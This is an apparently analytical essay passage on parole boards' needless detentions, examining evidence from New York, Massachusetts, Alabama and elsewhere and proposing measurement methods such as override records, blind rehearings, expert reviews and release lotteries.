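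Meier and colleagues also cite an estimate from the state of Georgia, where each month less in prison raised the chance of a return within three years by about 4 percent of its usual level, or roughly 35 percent over nine months. The same increase in New York would raise the violent arrest rate from 11.7 percent for release at expiry to about 16 percent for release at the hearing, which is well above the predicted 9 percent but below the doubled rate of 18 percent.

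The researchers' reply therefore holds for men near the end of their sentences, if one relies on the doubled figures. It doesn't hold for a man refused at 30 who might serve another ten years, because he could become much less dangerous in that time.

### Low risk and lawful punishment

Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Laqueur and Copus chose violent felonies partly because biased policing affects arrests for them less than arrests for drug possession. That helps with comparisons between racial groups but doesn't correct for the missed crimes. If the true number of violent men in the expiry group were double the number arrested, about 77 percent of the group would have been harmless instead of 88 percent. Missed crimes affect the comparison between the board and the model less, provided the police are about equally likely to catch the men each would release.

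A more serious objection is that New York law doesn't require the board to release every low-risk prisoner. The board must find a reasonable probability that the prisoner will obey the law, but also that release won't "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law." It can therefore lawfully refuse to release someone it considers harmless. Punishment is an omitted payoff in any comparison based on risk, and the 80 percent figure doesn't include it.

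The researchers have three replies. The first is that many people think risk should be the main consideration in parole. That is a moral claim that arrest data can't settle. The second is that people who value retribution still care about risk. This is true, but it doesn't follow that a board should rank prisoners by risk alone. The third, and strongest, is that the estimates measure the burden imposed by the law as well as by the board's decisions. A legislature that wants the board to punish should know how many people this keeps in prison who would do no harm if released.

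A refusal can therefore be a needless detention even when the board judged the risk correctly. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge they can't tell whether the board misjudged risk or cared about something else. They report that about 1 percent of the released men who had been convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board seems to have required a much lower risk before releasing murderers, either to punish them or to protect itself from criticism. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the murderers it released may have been unusually safe. A fairer test of the board's judgment would compare men convicted of the same crime.

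### Reasons the board gave

*Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examines what board members said when they refused parole. For this study, the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organization, read 168 hearing transcripts from 122 people, all serving life sentences. The expiry test can't cover these prisoners.

In 85 percent of the transcripts, the person had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. State rules require the board to explain a refusal of parole despite a low score, so these refusals resemble cautious overrides with written reasons.

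| Reason for refusal | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Original crime only | 60% |
| Original crime and public safety | 30% |
| Public safety only | 10% |

In most of the refusals, then, the board did not claim to rely on a forecast. In one decision, it wrote that the low scores "must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime." Only 3 percent of the refusals that cited public safety involved a high score for violence and arrest. The board may have known something that the score missed, but Heller and colleagues found that the board's explanations were often vague or referred back to the original crime.

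The sample can't show how common such reasons are across the state. The transcripts came from an organization that helps people apply for parole, and all were from hearings that ended in refusal. People serving life have also usually committed very serious crimes, as the study notes, so the original crime probably comes up more often in their hearings than in others.

Written reasons may not reveal motives either. The law allows the board to refuse parole because of the seriousness of the crime, and the courts rarely overturn its decisions. A member who fears being blamed for a release can therefore cite the crime without having to defend a prediction. The transcripts are good evidence that the board often refused people without relying on a high risk score, but they can't show whether members wanted to punish or feared blame.

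### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's board

If New York's board denied low-risk people parole because it misjudged them, better forecasts might help. Berk studied what happened when Pennsylvania's board began to receive machine-learning forecasts. Each forecast predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest, and came with a reliability rating.

In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were ready before the hearing and others came too late. The timing of the data determined which prisoners had a forecast, though Laqueur and Copus call the study a randomized experiment. Staff also gave priority to prisoners convicted of violence, who made up 54 percent of the group with forecasts and 34 percent of the group without.

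At first hearings, the board released 62 percent of prisoners without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. Berk considers this difference too small to matter. About half of it could be because the forecast group had a larger share of violent prisoners, whom the board released less often anyway. There is no sign that the forecasts led the board to release more people.

The evidence that the forecasts changed which people the board released is weaker than it first appears. Berk modeled the decisions the board made with forecasts, then used the model to project what the board would have decided with forecasts in the cases it heard without them. The projection reversed 48 percent of the refusals and 17 percent of the releases, or about 29 percent of all decisions. But models of this kind predicted the board's actual decisions correctly only about 70 percent of the time, so their ordinary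 errors could produce about as many apparent reversals. The projection also implies a release rate of about 70 percent, while the actual rate with forecasts was 58 percent. Berk warns against taking the numbers literally.

A second analysis compared prisoners released before and after the forecasts became routine. The odds of an arrest for a violent crime, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 percent, and the odds for other crimes fell by 19 percent. Given the odds just before the change, that is a drop from about 3.3 to 2.3 arrests for violent crimes per 100 people released, and from about 31 to 27 for other crimes. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as parole supervision, could have contributed.

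Combining these results with the release rates gives a rough estimate of the effect on needless detention. Without forecasts, the board released 62 of every 100 prisoners, and about 41 of them had no arrest. With forecasts, it released 58, and again about 41 had no arrest. If the two groups contained equal numbers of people who would not be arrested if released, needless detentions did not change. The whole benefit came from fewer failed releases, about 17 per 100 hearings instead of 21.

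### Parole decisions with both outcomes visible

Outcomes are easier to study when everyone has already been released. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined parole officers in Georgia who could override score-based recommendations about how closely to supervise someone. Among 8,352 people with scores near a cutoff, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and looser supervision for 941. Police could arrest people in either group, so the researchers had outcomes for both kinds of override.

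Within three years, 55 percent of people under stricter supervision were rearrested, compared with 63 percent of those under looser supervision and 62 percent of those whose officers followed the score. These figures don't show the effect of the overrides, because officers chose different kinds of people for stricter and looser supervision. The researchers compared officers with different override habits, treating the assignment of people to officers as random. They concluded that stricter supervision reduced arrests, while looser supervision made no detectable difference. The study still lacks each person's outcome under the other level of supervision, but the officers could learn from their cautious decisions as well as their lenient ones.

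Experiments can also avoid missing outcomes by using records of people who were never refused release. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), volunteers decided whether to grant parole, and the researchers scored each decision against the person's recorded reoffending in a well-known COMPAS dataset. The researchers could therefore count how often volunteers mistakenly refused parole to someone who did not reoffend.

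## What parole authorities do after a visible failure

Parole decisions would ratchet toward caution if visible failures made boards stricter and nothing of equal force made them more lenient. It is plausible that failures make boards stricter, because authorities investigate releases that end in serious crime but rarely investigate refusals. Grant rates, the share of parole hearings that end in a decision to release, can show whether boards then stay strict.

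### What sets off a review

In England and Wales, a review begins when someone under probation supervision appears in court charged with certain violent or sexual crimes, which officials call serious further offences. *Serious Further Offences bulletin 2025* (2025) reports 872 notifications of such cases in 2024/25, the highest number in the series. In most years, 50 to 60 percent of notifications have led to a conviction for a serious further offence. *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that HM Inspectorate of Probation rated 53 percent of the 90 reviews it checked as requiring improvement.

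If the Parole Board released the person, its Review Committee also examines that decision. The committee asks whether the information the panel had at the time justified the decision, so a bad outcome doesn't automatically count as a bad decision. The Parole Board's *Review Committee Annual Report to Management Committee 2023/2024* covers 32 cases. The committee found 15 of the decisions justified (most panels would have done the same), 14 understandable (some panels might have decided differently) and 3 not justified. One of the 32 people was acquitted after the committee had graded their release "not justified".

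The committee sends the board's members a summary of lessons every quarter. Reviewing failures is a sensible way to find careless decisions, but a poor way to learn what predicts crime. Suppose 8 of the 32 people had missed a treatment course in prison. The committee might then warn panels about missed courses. But if a quarter of everyone the board released had also missed one, missing a course didn't predict failure, and panels that followed the warning would refuse people for no good reason. To notice this, the committee would need to look at successful releases too.

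The Parole Board refused to release 12,790 prisoners and released 3,872 in 2024/25, according to its annual report. It received 26 referrals for serious further offences. If one refusal in ten was needless, there would have been about 49 needless refusals for every referral. The board's chair can refer other kinds of decision to the Review Committee, which might in principle include refusals, but each of the 32 reviews arose from a charge against a released person.

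Prisoners can challenge a refusal of parole. In New York, for example, a prisoner who wins an appeal gets a new hearing, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*. But an appeal can show that the board broke the rules without showing that the prisoner would have done no harm if released.

None of these procedures counts needless refusals. Prison Legal News' *Parole Denials Based Upon Assumptions* describes an outside group's attempt to count them in Michigan. The Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending examined 76,721 prisoners who first left prison between 1986 and 1999 and concluded that the state had held 9,664 people convicted of assaults or sex offenses for one to four extra years although they would not have committed new crimes. The count relies on how people behaved after their later release, but the group found that people held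 two to four years longer succeeded about as often as those released on time, which makes a large error less likely.

### Massachusetts after December 2010

The Massachusetts parole board voted unanimously to release Dominic Cinelli, who was serving three life sentences, and he left prison in March 2009. One member had told him at the hearing that he was a "very, very, very high risk", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Massachusetts killing shines light on state parole boards* (2011). On December 26, 2010, Cinelli shot and killed John Maguire, a Woburn police officer, during a robbery. The governor forced five board members to resign and appointed a new chair, CBS News' *11 Mass. Convicts Serving Life Sentences To Be Paroled* (2011) reports.

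Releases on parole fell from 1,028 in 2010 to 435 in 2011, according to figures from prisoner advocates in WBUR's *Fewer Mass. Inmates Being Granted Parole* (2012). The grant rate for people in county jails, who serve shorter sentences, fell from 64 to 46 percent. WBUR's *After Board Shakeup, Parole Rates Down In 2011* (2011) reported that the new chair acknowledged the slowdown but denied that it was a reaction to the murder.

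The longest series covers people serving life sentences. The figures up to 2013 come from WBUR and the writer and parole reform advocate Jean Trounstine, in *Parole in Massachusetts* and *Lifer Parole in Mass=NOT*. Later figures come from BINJ, a nonprofit newsroom that tracks the parole board's decisions.

| Period | Life-sentence cases granted parole |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% |
| 2010 | 33% |
| April 2011 to March 2012 | 12% |
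| 2012 | 19% |
| January to May 2013 | 14% |
| Under chair Paul Treseler | 26% |
| Under chair Glorianne Moroney | 46% |
| Under chair Tina Hurley, until April 2025 | 66% |

The sources may not count grants in the same way. Trounstine also gives a rate of 5 percent for 2016, much lower than any figure in the table. But the rate clearly fell by more than half after the killing and stayed low for years. Cramer (2018), in *Parole board still slow to release inmates*, reported that critics were still calling the board slow to release people that year. The rate then rose well above its level before the killing.

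Part of the latest rise comes from a change in who can seek parole. According to *Parole rate is up in Mass., including for people with life sentences* (2026), a court decision known as *Mattis* allowed some people who had expected to die in prison to seek it, so the board now considers a different group. But the rate had already passed its 2010 level under Moroney, before that decision.

### Alabama after July 2018

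In July 2018, Alabama authorities charged Jimmy O'Neal Spencer with killing two women and a child, eight months after his release on parole. The next year, the governor signed a law that changed how the state appoints the three members of its parole board, according to WBHM's *Parole denied for 90% of Alabama inmates, a new low*. The rates below are for fiscal years, which end in September.

| Fiscal year | Grant rate |
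|---|---|
| 2018 | 53% |
| 2019 | 31% |
| 2020 | 20% |
| 2021 | 15% |
| 2022 | 10% |
| 2023 | 8% |
| 2024 | about 20% |
| 2025, first quarter | 26% |
| 2026, first two months | 17% |

Alabama Public Radio (2023) reported the parole rates for 2019 to 2022, and Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported those for 2018, 2023 and 2024. The rate fell fastest at first and then more slowly, as in the moving-threshold model, but any falling rate has to slow as it approaches zero. The rate also started unusually high. Cason, in *Alabama parole rate far short of board’s own recommended guidelines*, reports an average of 37 percent over the ten years before fiscal 2021, so the rate might have fallen somewhat even without the killings. But 8 percent is still far below that average.

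The board then came under pressure to release more people. After a press investigation of the board, two of its three members began voting for release more often, according to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, which estimates that about 250 more people got out as a result. In October 2024, state lawmakers questioned the board's chair about the low grant rate. By the end of that year, the rate was the highest since 2019, according to Alabama Daily News' *Alabama parole grant rate climbs to highest level since 2019*.

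The recovery didn't last. The governor appointed a new chair in mid-2025, and the grant rate for October and November was 17 percent, down from 29 percent a year earlier, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* (2025). Seven years after the killings, Alabama was granting parole less than half as often as it used to.

### South Dakota in 2026

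In April 2026, a man on parole shot a police officer in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. *Parole on the decline in SD* (Rooney, 2026) reported that the board granted parole in 57 percent of hearings in 2024, but in only 40 percent of those held by July 2026. The decline began before the shooting and became steeper afterward. The 40 percent figure covers hearings both before and after the shooting, so we can't tell how much of the decline came afterward without more detail, such as monthly rates.

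All three episodes are also weaker evidence because reporters have less reason to write about a killing when the grant rate doesn't fall afterward. A fair test would list every serious crime by a parolee and compare grant rates before and after each one.

### Judges who hear about a failure

Angelova and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they measured how bail judges reacted to a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually, a different judge had released that person. The researchers compared 51 judges who had such a hearing with 9 who never did, and also with judges who had not yet had one.

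Release rates in unrelated cases fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four court shifts. The fall was largest in the second shift, and rates were back to normal by the fourth. Cautious overrides rose by 5.2 points, so nearly all the extra detentions were of people recommended for release based on their risk scores. The release rate fell by 10 points for nonwhite defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

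The quick return to normal supports the researchers' view that the judges were overreacting, because a judge who had learned something would not forget it within four shifts. The failure rate did not detectably change, but this is weaker evidence because the true change could have been about 5 points in either direction.

This is the best evidence that visible failures cause stricter decisions, but it also counts against a ratchet. A reaction that disappears within four shifts can't build up unless another such case arrives before it fades. However, these judges kept their jobs, while in Massachusetts and Alabama the state changed the board or the way it chose members, which could make a brief reaction permanent.

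### A board that stayed stricter for years

A parole board can also stay strict for years without new members. In *How do Parole Boards Respond to Large, Societal Shocks?*, McConnell, Tan and Zapryanova (2024) studied Georgia's board after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They compared Muslim and non-Muslim prisoners, all Black men, whose cases came up in the year before or after the attacks. The prison system had recorded each man's religion at intake, before the attacks.

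The chance of parole for Muslim prisoners fell by 12 percentage points relative to other prisoners, and they spent about 200 more days in prison. The researchers found no change in the men's conduct in prison that could explain this. The effect three to four years later was statistically indistinguishable from the effect in the first year. The same five people sat on the board throughout the main comparison.

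The study shows that a board can treat a group more harshly for years after an event that its members had no part in and that revealed nothing about how they would behave on parole. The attacks were not a failed release, however. Public hostility toward Muslims also continued, so the board may have been responding to a lasting pressure rather than a single event. The effect was larger for men with a higher predicted risk of reoffending. This would happen whether the board thought Muslim prisoners were more dangerous or accepted less risk from them, because a small change in perceived danger or accepted risk matters most for people near the release threshold.

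### Release rates that rose again

New York's record doesn't fit a pattern in which grant rates fall after each failure and don't recover. Rates would follow that pattern if nothing increased release as strongly as failures reduce it. The rates below come from the hearing counts in *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied*, which New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law published in 2024 and updated in 2025.

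| Year | All | People of color | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, from June | 24% | 22% | 28% |
| 2017 | 30% | 28% | 35% |
| 2018 | 42% | 40% | 47% |
| 2019 | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| 2020 | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| 2021 | 36% | 35% | 39% |
| 2022 | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| 2023 | 38% | 34% | 48% |
| 2024 | 40% | 35% | 49% |
| 2025, to March | 39% | 34% | 48% |

The sharp rise in 2017 and 2018, which Laqueur and Copus used to check their predictions, followed newspaper investigations and new appointments to the board. King, Kim and Henrichson, in *New York Criminal Justice System Data Hub*, describe a decline from 42 percent in 2018 to 37 percent in 2023, but in the yearly figures the rate was lowest in 2022 and then recovered. The Vera Institute reports a rate of 45 percent for October 2025, but one month of 662 hearings is not enough to establish a trend.

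From 2018 to 2024, the rate fell by about 4 points for people of color and rose by about 2 points for white people. These figures don't adjust for the crimes people had committed, so they can't show that the board treated similar people differently, but they do show that a board can become stricter toward one group while its overall rate hardly changes. The number of people released also fell by a third, from 4,184 to 2,807, mostly because the board held fewer hearings.

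New York's parole board had raised its release rate once before. From 2000 to 2005, it released only 3 to 5 percent of people convicted of the most serious violent felonies. Prisoners sued the state over these rates in early 2006. The rate rose above 11 percent that year and above 15 percent in the first seven months of 2007, under a new governor, according to a New York Law Journal report that Building Bridges (2007) reprinted.

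In California, the courts were the main force behind the rise in parole for people serving life sentences. A 2008 ruling required evidence that a prisoner was still dangerous before the state could refuse parole. Levin reports that the number of lifers paroled began to grow significantly the next year. California's governor can reverse the board's decision to parole someone convicted of murder. KQED's *Behind California's Dramatic Increase in Lifers Freed From Prison* reports that Governor Davis reversed at least 90 percent of these decisions every year and Governor Schwarzenegger at least 60 percent, but Governor Brown reversed fewer than 20 percent. Brown's office said that between January 2011 and June 2012, courts had overturned 111 of 158 Schwarzenegger reversals.

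One killing was enough to transform the Massachusetts board and tighten release, but loosening it usually took a lawsuit, a court ruling or an investigation of many refusals. Pressure to loosen release can be just as strong, but someone has to gather the evidence first.

National figures suggest that parole release has become stricter. In *Parole in Perspective*, Wang (2025) compared the latest grant rates with those of 2019 for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns for parole reform. Rates had fallen in 21 states and risen in 7. If rises and falls were equally likely and the states independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 times. But the same pandemic affected all the states, and Wang doesn't link the declines to particular crimes. Rates in 2023 or 2024 still ranged from 4 percent in South Carolina to 76 percent in Wyoming, whereas they would all eventually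 have fallen close to zero if boards had kept becoming stricter and nothing had reversed it.

In every month that Wang examined, boards in two of these states, Alabama and West Virginia, granted parole far less often than their guidelines recommended. These refusals resemble cautious overrides, though the guidelines are based on more than a risk score. South Dakota was one of the seven states where the rate had risen, but that was before the 2026 decline.

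### Learning from failures and fear of blame

A failed release can lead a board to raise its estimate of other prisoners' risk. For a board with a long record, one failure should change that estimate very little. A Boston Globe analysis, reposted by the Jailhouse Lawyers Blog (2011), found that 34.3 percent of paroled lifers in Massachusetts had gone back to prison, including 19.4 percent (39 people) who went back for breaking parole rules. These figures imply about 201 parolees, of whom 30 went back for other reasons, presumably new crimes. One more parolee returning for such reasons would raise the share who did so from 14.9 to 15.3 percent.

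After Maguire's death, the board could not say how often its releases of serious offenders went wrong. Learning the full rate could therefore have given it good reason to be more cautious, especially since many people in criminal justice believed that lifers rarely returned to prison. But that can't easily explain why the grant rate also fell for people in county jails.

Fear of blame could produce the same tightening even if the board's estimates of risk stay the same. Suppose a board considers a failed release four times as bad as a needless detention, so it releases people whose estimated risk of failure is below 20 percent. If members see colleagues lose their jobs over a killing by someone they released, they may start to treat a failed release as nine times as bad. The threshold then falls to 10 percent, and the board refuses someone with a 15 percent risk whom it would have released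 before.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what members believed as well as how they voted. Members could record a risk estimate for each prisoner before voting. If they had learned from a failure, their estimates for similar prisoners would rise. If they feared blame, their estimates would stay the same, but they would refuse parole at lower estimated risk. Because a member might inflate an estimate to justify a refusal, it would be safer to collect the estimates confidentially and on old cases the member no longer has to decide.

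Researchers could also compare crimes that were equally serious but received different amounts of publicity. These crimes provide about the same information about risk, so a board that was only learning about risk would react to them equally, while one that feared blame would react more to those with more publicity.

New appointments make the comparison harder, because stricter members could lower the grant rate even if no one had learned anything or become afraid. Individual voting records would show whether members who stayed on the board voted differently afterward. Wang found that only Oklahoma and Texas publish members' voting totals, and that most boards don't publish even basic statistics about grants and denials.

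## Ways to find and record needless detention

A parole board can start by counting how often it overrides its guideline in each direction, without guessing how anyone would have behaved if released. The Colorado Division of Criminal Justice's annual report, *Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions*, compares the board's decisions with the recommendations of an advisory guideline based on each prisoner's risk and readiness for release. Colorado calls a refusal a deferral. The figures from 2019 onward cover only regular hearings.

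| Fiscal year | Deferred despite a recommendation to release | Released despite a recommendation to defer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,167 | 300 |
| 2019 | 698 | 453 |
| 2020 | 574 | 747 |
| 2021 | 566 | 438 |
| 2022 | 723 | 237 |
| 2023 | 934 | 151 |

The deferrals resemble cautious overrides, and they outnumbered the lenient ones in every year shown except 2020. The ratio was about seven to one in 2014 and six to one in 2023.

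These counts don't show how many deferrals were needless, or how many had anything to do with risk. Written reasons would help answer the second question. In Colorado, *C.R.S. Section 17-22.5-404* requires official forms that record the rationale for the board's decisions. Some states lack even basic figures. Wang found data on parole grants between 2019 and 2024 for only 29 of the 35 states that use discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences.

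### Reporting expected needless detentions

A two-sided record adds outcomes to the counts of overrides. For lenient overrides, it shows what happened, and for cautious ones, what the score predicts would have happened if the person had been released. For the official in the earlier example, who made 100 overrides in each direction, the record would look like this:

| | Lenient overrides | Cautious overrides |
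|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted risk | 40% | 10% |
| Failures | 35 observed | about 10 expected if released |
| People who would do no harm | 65 observed | about 90 expected (needless detentions) |
| The same, if true risk is double the prediction | 65 observed | about 80 expected (needless detentions) |

Doubling the risk lowers the number of needless detentions only from 90 to 80, but it changes how the overrides should be judged. The earlier scale counts a needless detention as 1 and a failed release as 4. If the score is right, detaining the 100 people caused a harm of 90, while releasing them would have caused a harm of 40. If the true risk is 20 percent, either choice causes a harm of 80. To show this difference, a record should give both the number of needless detentions and the number of failures that detention probably prevented.

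The bigger problem is that the figure of 90 comes from the score that the official overrode. If the official was right about the threatening letters and the true risk was 50 percent, the record would still show 90 needless detentions instead of 50. Every cautious override involves a low score, so if the board grades officials by the score alone, these overrides will always appear to be wrong. A board could also improve its record without releasing anyone, by switching to a score that rates everyone as riskier.

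The range from 80 to 90 is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for its lower end. Laqueur and Copus doubled the predicted risks in New York after checking them against men who had left prison at the end of their sentences. A board without such a check would have to report a range from 0 to 100.

Once a board has a score, keeping the record takes little work. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) explains that Laqueur and Copus want algorithms to diagnose problems in parole systems, not to replace the people who decide. Saving everything that officials see would make the estimates more credible, as it did for Imai and colleagues in Utah. But Steging and Zbiegień warn that filling in missing outcomes can shift responsibility between judges and the people who build the model.

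### Following people who were refused and later freed

Many people a board refuses to release go free within a few years. The board could record an estimate of each person's risk at the time of refusal, follow everyone for a fixed period after release, and publish the results by how long people waited between refusal and release. People released soon after a refusal provide the best evidence, because they have had the least time to change. The main difficulties are matching prison records with arrest records and waiting for results. For someone refused in 2026 and released in 2028, a three-year follow-up ends in 2031. The results would also exclude people who die in prison.

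A British study shows the value of recording what board members believed. Hood, Shute and colleagues (2002), in *Sex Offenders Emerging from Long-Term Imprisonment*, followed 162 prisoners for four years and 94 for six, and compared their records with Parole Board members' judgments of their risk. According to *Reconviction Rates of Serious Sex Offenders and Assessments of Their Risk*, a summary of the findings, nine out of ten prisoners whom members considered high risk had no new conviction for a sexual offense within four years. Every prisoner who did have a new sexual conviction had been judged dangerous or high risk by at least one panel member. A statistical score called Static-99 wrongly flagged fewer people but missed more of those who reoffended.

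If new convictions captured all the harm, detaining everyone in the high-risk group would make sense only to someone who considers a failed release more than about nine times as bad as a needless detention. Many sexual offenses never lead to a conviction, so the true threshold must be lower. Even so, the members could learn from these figures how often the outcomes they feared most occurred, which they could not have learned from the board's ordinary records.

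In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The Evidence Base of Parole Board Decisions* (2022), Martin Jones, then chief executive of the Parole Board for England and Wales, said that the board had decided in the previous year that 12,000 people should stay in prison, at about £50,000 a year each. Keeping all of them in prison for another year would cost about £600 million. Following up the 12,000 would take far less work per person than the board's reviews of serious further offenses, because most of the work would be matching records.

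### Blind second hearings

A board could also send a random sample of refusals to a new panel that doesn't know the first result. The new panel could hold a new hearing or review the file and a recording of the first hearing, with the decision removed. The board would need to mix in some cases that ended in release, or the panel would know that every case was a refusal.

The share of refusals that the second panel reverses measures how much the outcome depends on which panel hears the case. Jones told the committee that the Parole Board had released about 23 percent of the people it reviewed over seven years. Second panels would therefore release about 23 percent of the people whom first panels had refused if results were pure luck, and none if panels were perfectly consistent. A reversal rate of 12 percent would be about halfway between these two rates.

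Jones said that a hearing lasts perhaps three hours and that panels usually have three members. Rehearing 1 percent of the board's 12,790 refusals in 2024/25 would therefore take about 1,150 hours of members' time, plus preparation. The preparation could take longer than the hearings because the files are many hundreds of pages long.

A reversal shows that two panels disagreed, but not which was right. If the board then releases the person, it can observe the outcome for someone it had first decided to hold. Agreement is also weak evidence, because two panels may make the same mistake. Jones argued that decisions were consistent because 90 percent of them matched the evidence of prison and probation staff. But panels that rely on the same reports would agree just as often if the reports were too pessimistic.

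Since 2019, prisoners and the government have been able to ask the Parole Board to reconsider a decision, but only on the grounds that it was irrational or unfair. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the governor's office in California reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of denials. After a denial, a prisoner there waits 3 to 15 years for another hearing.

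Bell and colleagues propose using software to find parole denials that should be reviewed. They obtained 35,105 hearing transcripts, partly through a lawsuit, and planned to extract about 50 facts from each. The software would then compare each denial with the most similar cases. If the board releases 90 percent of people who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programs and avoided discipline for 5 years, the software would flag the other 10 percent. A denial doesn't become final for 120 days, which leaves time for a review.

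Reviewing unusual refusals should find more reversals per hearing than reviewing a random sample, but it can find only departures from the board's usual pattern. If the board refuses nearly everyone with a certain kind of case, none of those refusals will look unusual. Bell and colleagues raise the same problem for race. If Black candidates are less likely to get parole, a program that looks only for anomalies may flag fewer of their denials, so they insist on studying the board's overall patterns as well. A random sample would include these cases, although the second panel might repeat the first panel's mistake.

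Language models could provide a cheaper second reading. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. This measures agreement with the officials, so it can't show whether the officials or the models were right about the people they would refuse.

### Expert judgments of what would have happened

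Doctors face a similar problem with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If they expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues studied 2,391 patients at one American center. Of these, 26 percent recovered consciousness and left the hospital, but 60 percent died after doctors had limited treatment or other organs had failed. If everyone in the second group could have recovered, the recovery rate would have been 86 percent.

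The researchers asked 38 experts from several countries to narrow this range. Groups of three or four examined each patient's records, scans and brain recordings by video conference. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 36 percent of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1 percent. In 16 percent, they all put it at 1 percent or more, and in the other 48 percent they disagreed about whether it was below 1 percent. In 86 percent of all cases, every expert estimated a chance below 10 percent.

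The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The lowest estimate for any of them was between 25 and 50 percent. When experts rated 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers hardly changed. But these checks can't show whether the many low estimates were correct, because the test included no patients who had received full treatment and failed to recover. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and they had learned their profession from the same one-sided record. The work took 1,032 expert-hours, or about 43 minutes per unknown case.

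Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train and test prediction models. One model learned only from patients with known outcomes, while another also learned to match the experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknown. The two models ranked patients with known outcomes equally well. For the other patients, the first model's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the second.

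The second model achieved this partly by lowering its estimates for everyone, including patients who had recovered. For patients with known outcomes, its probabilities were worse on a standard measure of error than if it had given each patient a 50 percent chance. A less extreme version matched the experts less closely but worsened these probabilities less. Shen and colleagues warn that the experts' guesses may be wrong, so a model that matches them more closely is not necessarily more accurate.

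For parole, experts could review the files of refused prisoners mixed with those of released people whose outcomes the researchers know, including both failures and successes. If the experts can't tell the failures from the successes, their guesses about refused prisoners are worth little. They may well fail, because violence depends on situations that haven't arisen yet, whereas a coma patient's recovery depends largely on an injury that doctors can partly measure. The psychiatrists who assessed New York defendants showed no detectable skill at predicting violence.

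Parole researchers can partly check their experts' guesses because many refused prisoners later go free, whereas the doctors could never learn what would have happened to a patient who died. But a wrong guess could do more harm in parole, since the prisoner is still alive to be affected by it. A note that he "would have reoffended" could count against him at his next hearing, and he would have no way to disprove it. Boards should therefore keep such estimates out of individual files. Recruiting experts from places that release more people might also help. In the medical study, experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

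### Random release near the threshold

A board can obtain missing outcomes by releasing some people at random. This adds the least expected harm near the release threshold, where the board has little reason to prefer either choice. A threshold of 20 percent implies that the predicted harm is four times as bad as a needless detention. If a needless detention counts as 1, releasing someone at 22 percent risk has an expected harm of 0.88 and detaining them has an expected harm of 0.78, a difference of a tenth of one needless detention. The board would learn little about people far above the threshold from releases near it.

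A lottery could also settle the argument over cautious overrides without relying on the score. Suppose the board randomly chose 20 of the official's 100 cautious overrides and released those people. About 2 would fail if the score is right, and about 10 would fail if the true risk is 50 percent. Twenty releases would usually be enough to distinguish between these two risks. Distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk would take about 100 releases.

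A bail lottery, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Justice Study* (2022), is already under way in Texas and Nebraska. Participants are nonviolent arrestees who probably can't afford their bail and who agree to take part. Each has a 50–50 chance, drawn by computer, that a nonprofit will pay it. The others go through the ordinary process and can still get out if they find the money. The researchers expected to enroll about 2,200 people by the end of March 2026, and the study runs until 2029. They are mainly studying how jail affects people's lives, but they will also track crime. The lottery winners' records will show roughly what the others would have done if a nonprofit had paid their bail.

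Kentucky obtained similar information from a rule that automatically released people who had low risk scores and had been arrested for certain minor offenses. Most of them would otherwise have faced financial conditions. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2022) found that the rule cut pretrial detention by more than 25 person-years a year, with no detectable effect on rearrest before trial. People with more serious charges or higher scores stayed in the ordinary process, so they could serve as a comparison group (Albright, 2025). Unlike a lottery, this method has to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Both programs cover people accused of less serious crimes, so neither can show what would happen if boards released more people convicted of violence.

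### The ethics of a lottery

The most serious objection is that the bail study gets consent from its participants but not from the people they might harm. If a board released 100 people who each had a 20 percent risk of committing a violent crime, about 20 would commit one, and their victims could fairly ask why the state had left the decision to chance.

A board could limit this risk by keeping the number of releases the same. If it would have released 100 of the 200 people near the threshold, choosing the 100 by lot adds failures only if the board would have chosen better than chance. But some people whom the board would have released will stay in prison because they lost the draw. The bail study avoids this problem because its lottery only adds releases. A designer therefore has to decide whether the harm from the experiment will fall on potential victims or on prisoners.

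A lottery also treats people with identical files differently for no reason to do with either of them. Supporters can reply that everyone in the draw has the same chance, unlike when the result depends on which panel hears a case. This is a good reply where the board has no basis for choosing. But Jones told the committee that the Parole Board must release anyone whose detention is no longer necessary to protect the public, and can't release anyone else. That seems to rule out a lottery, so Parliament would probably have to change the law first.

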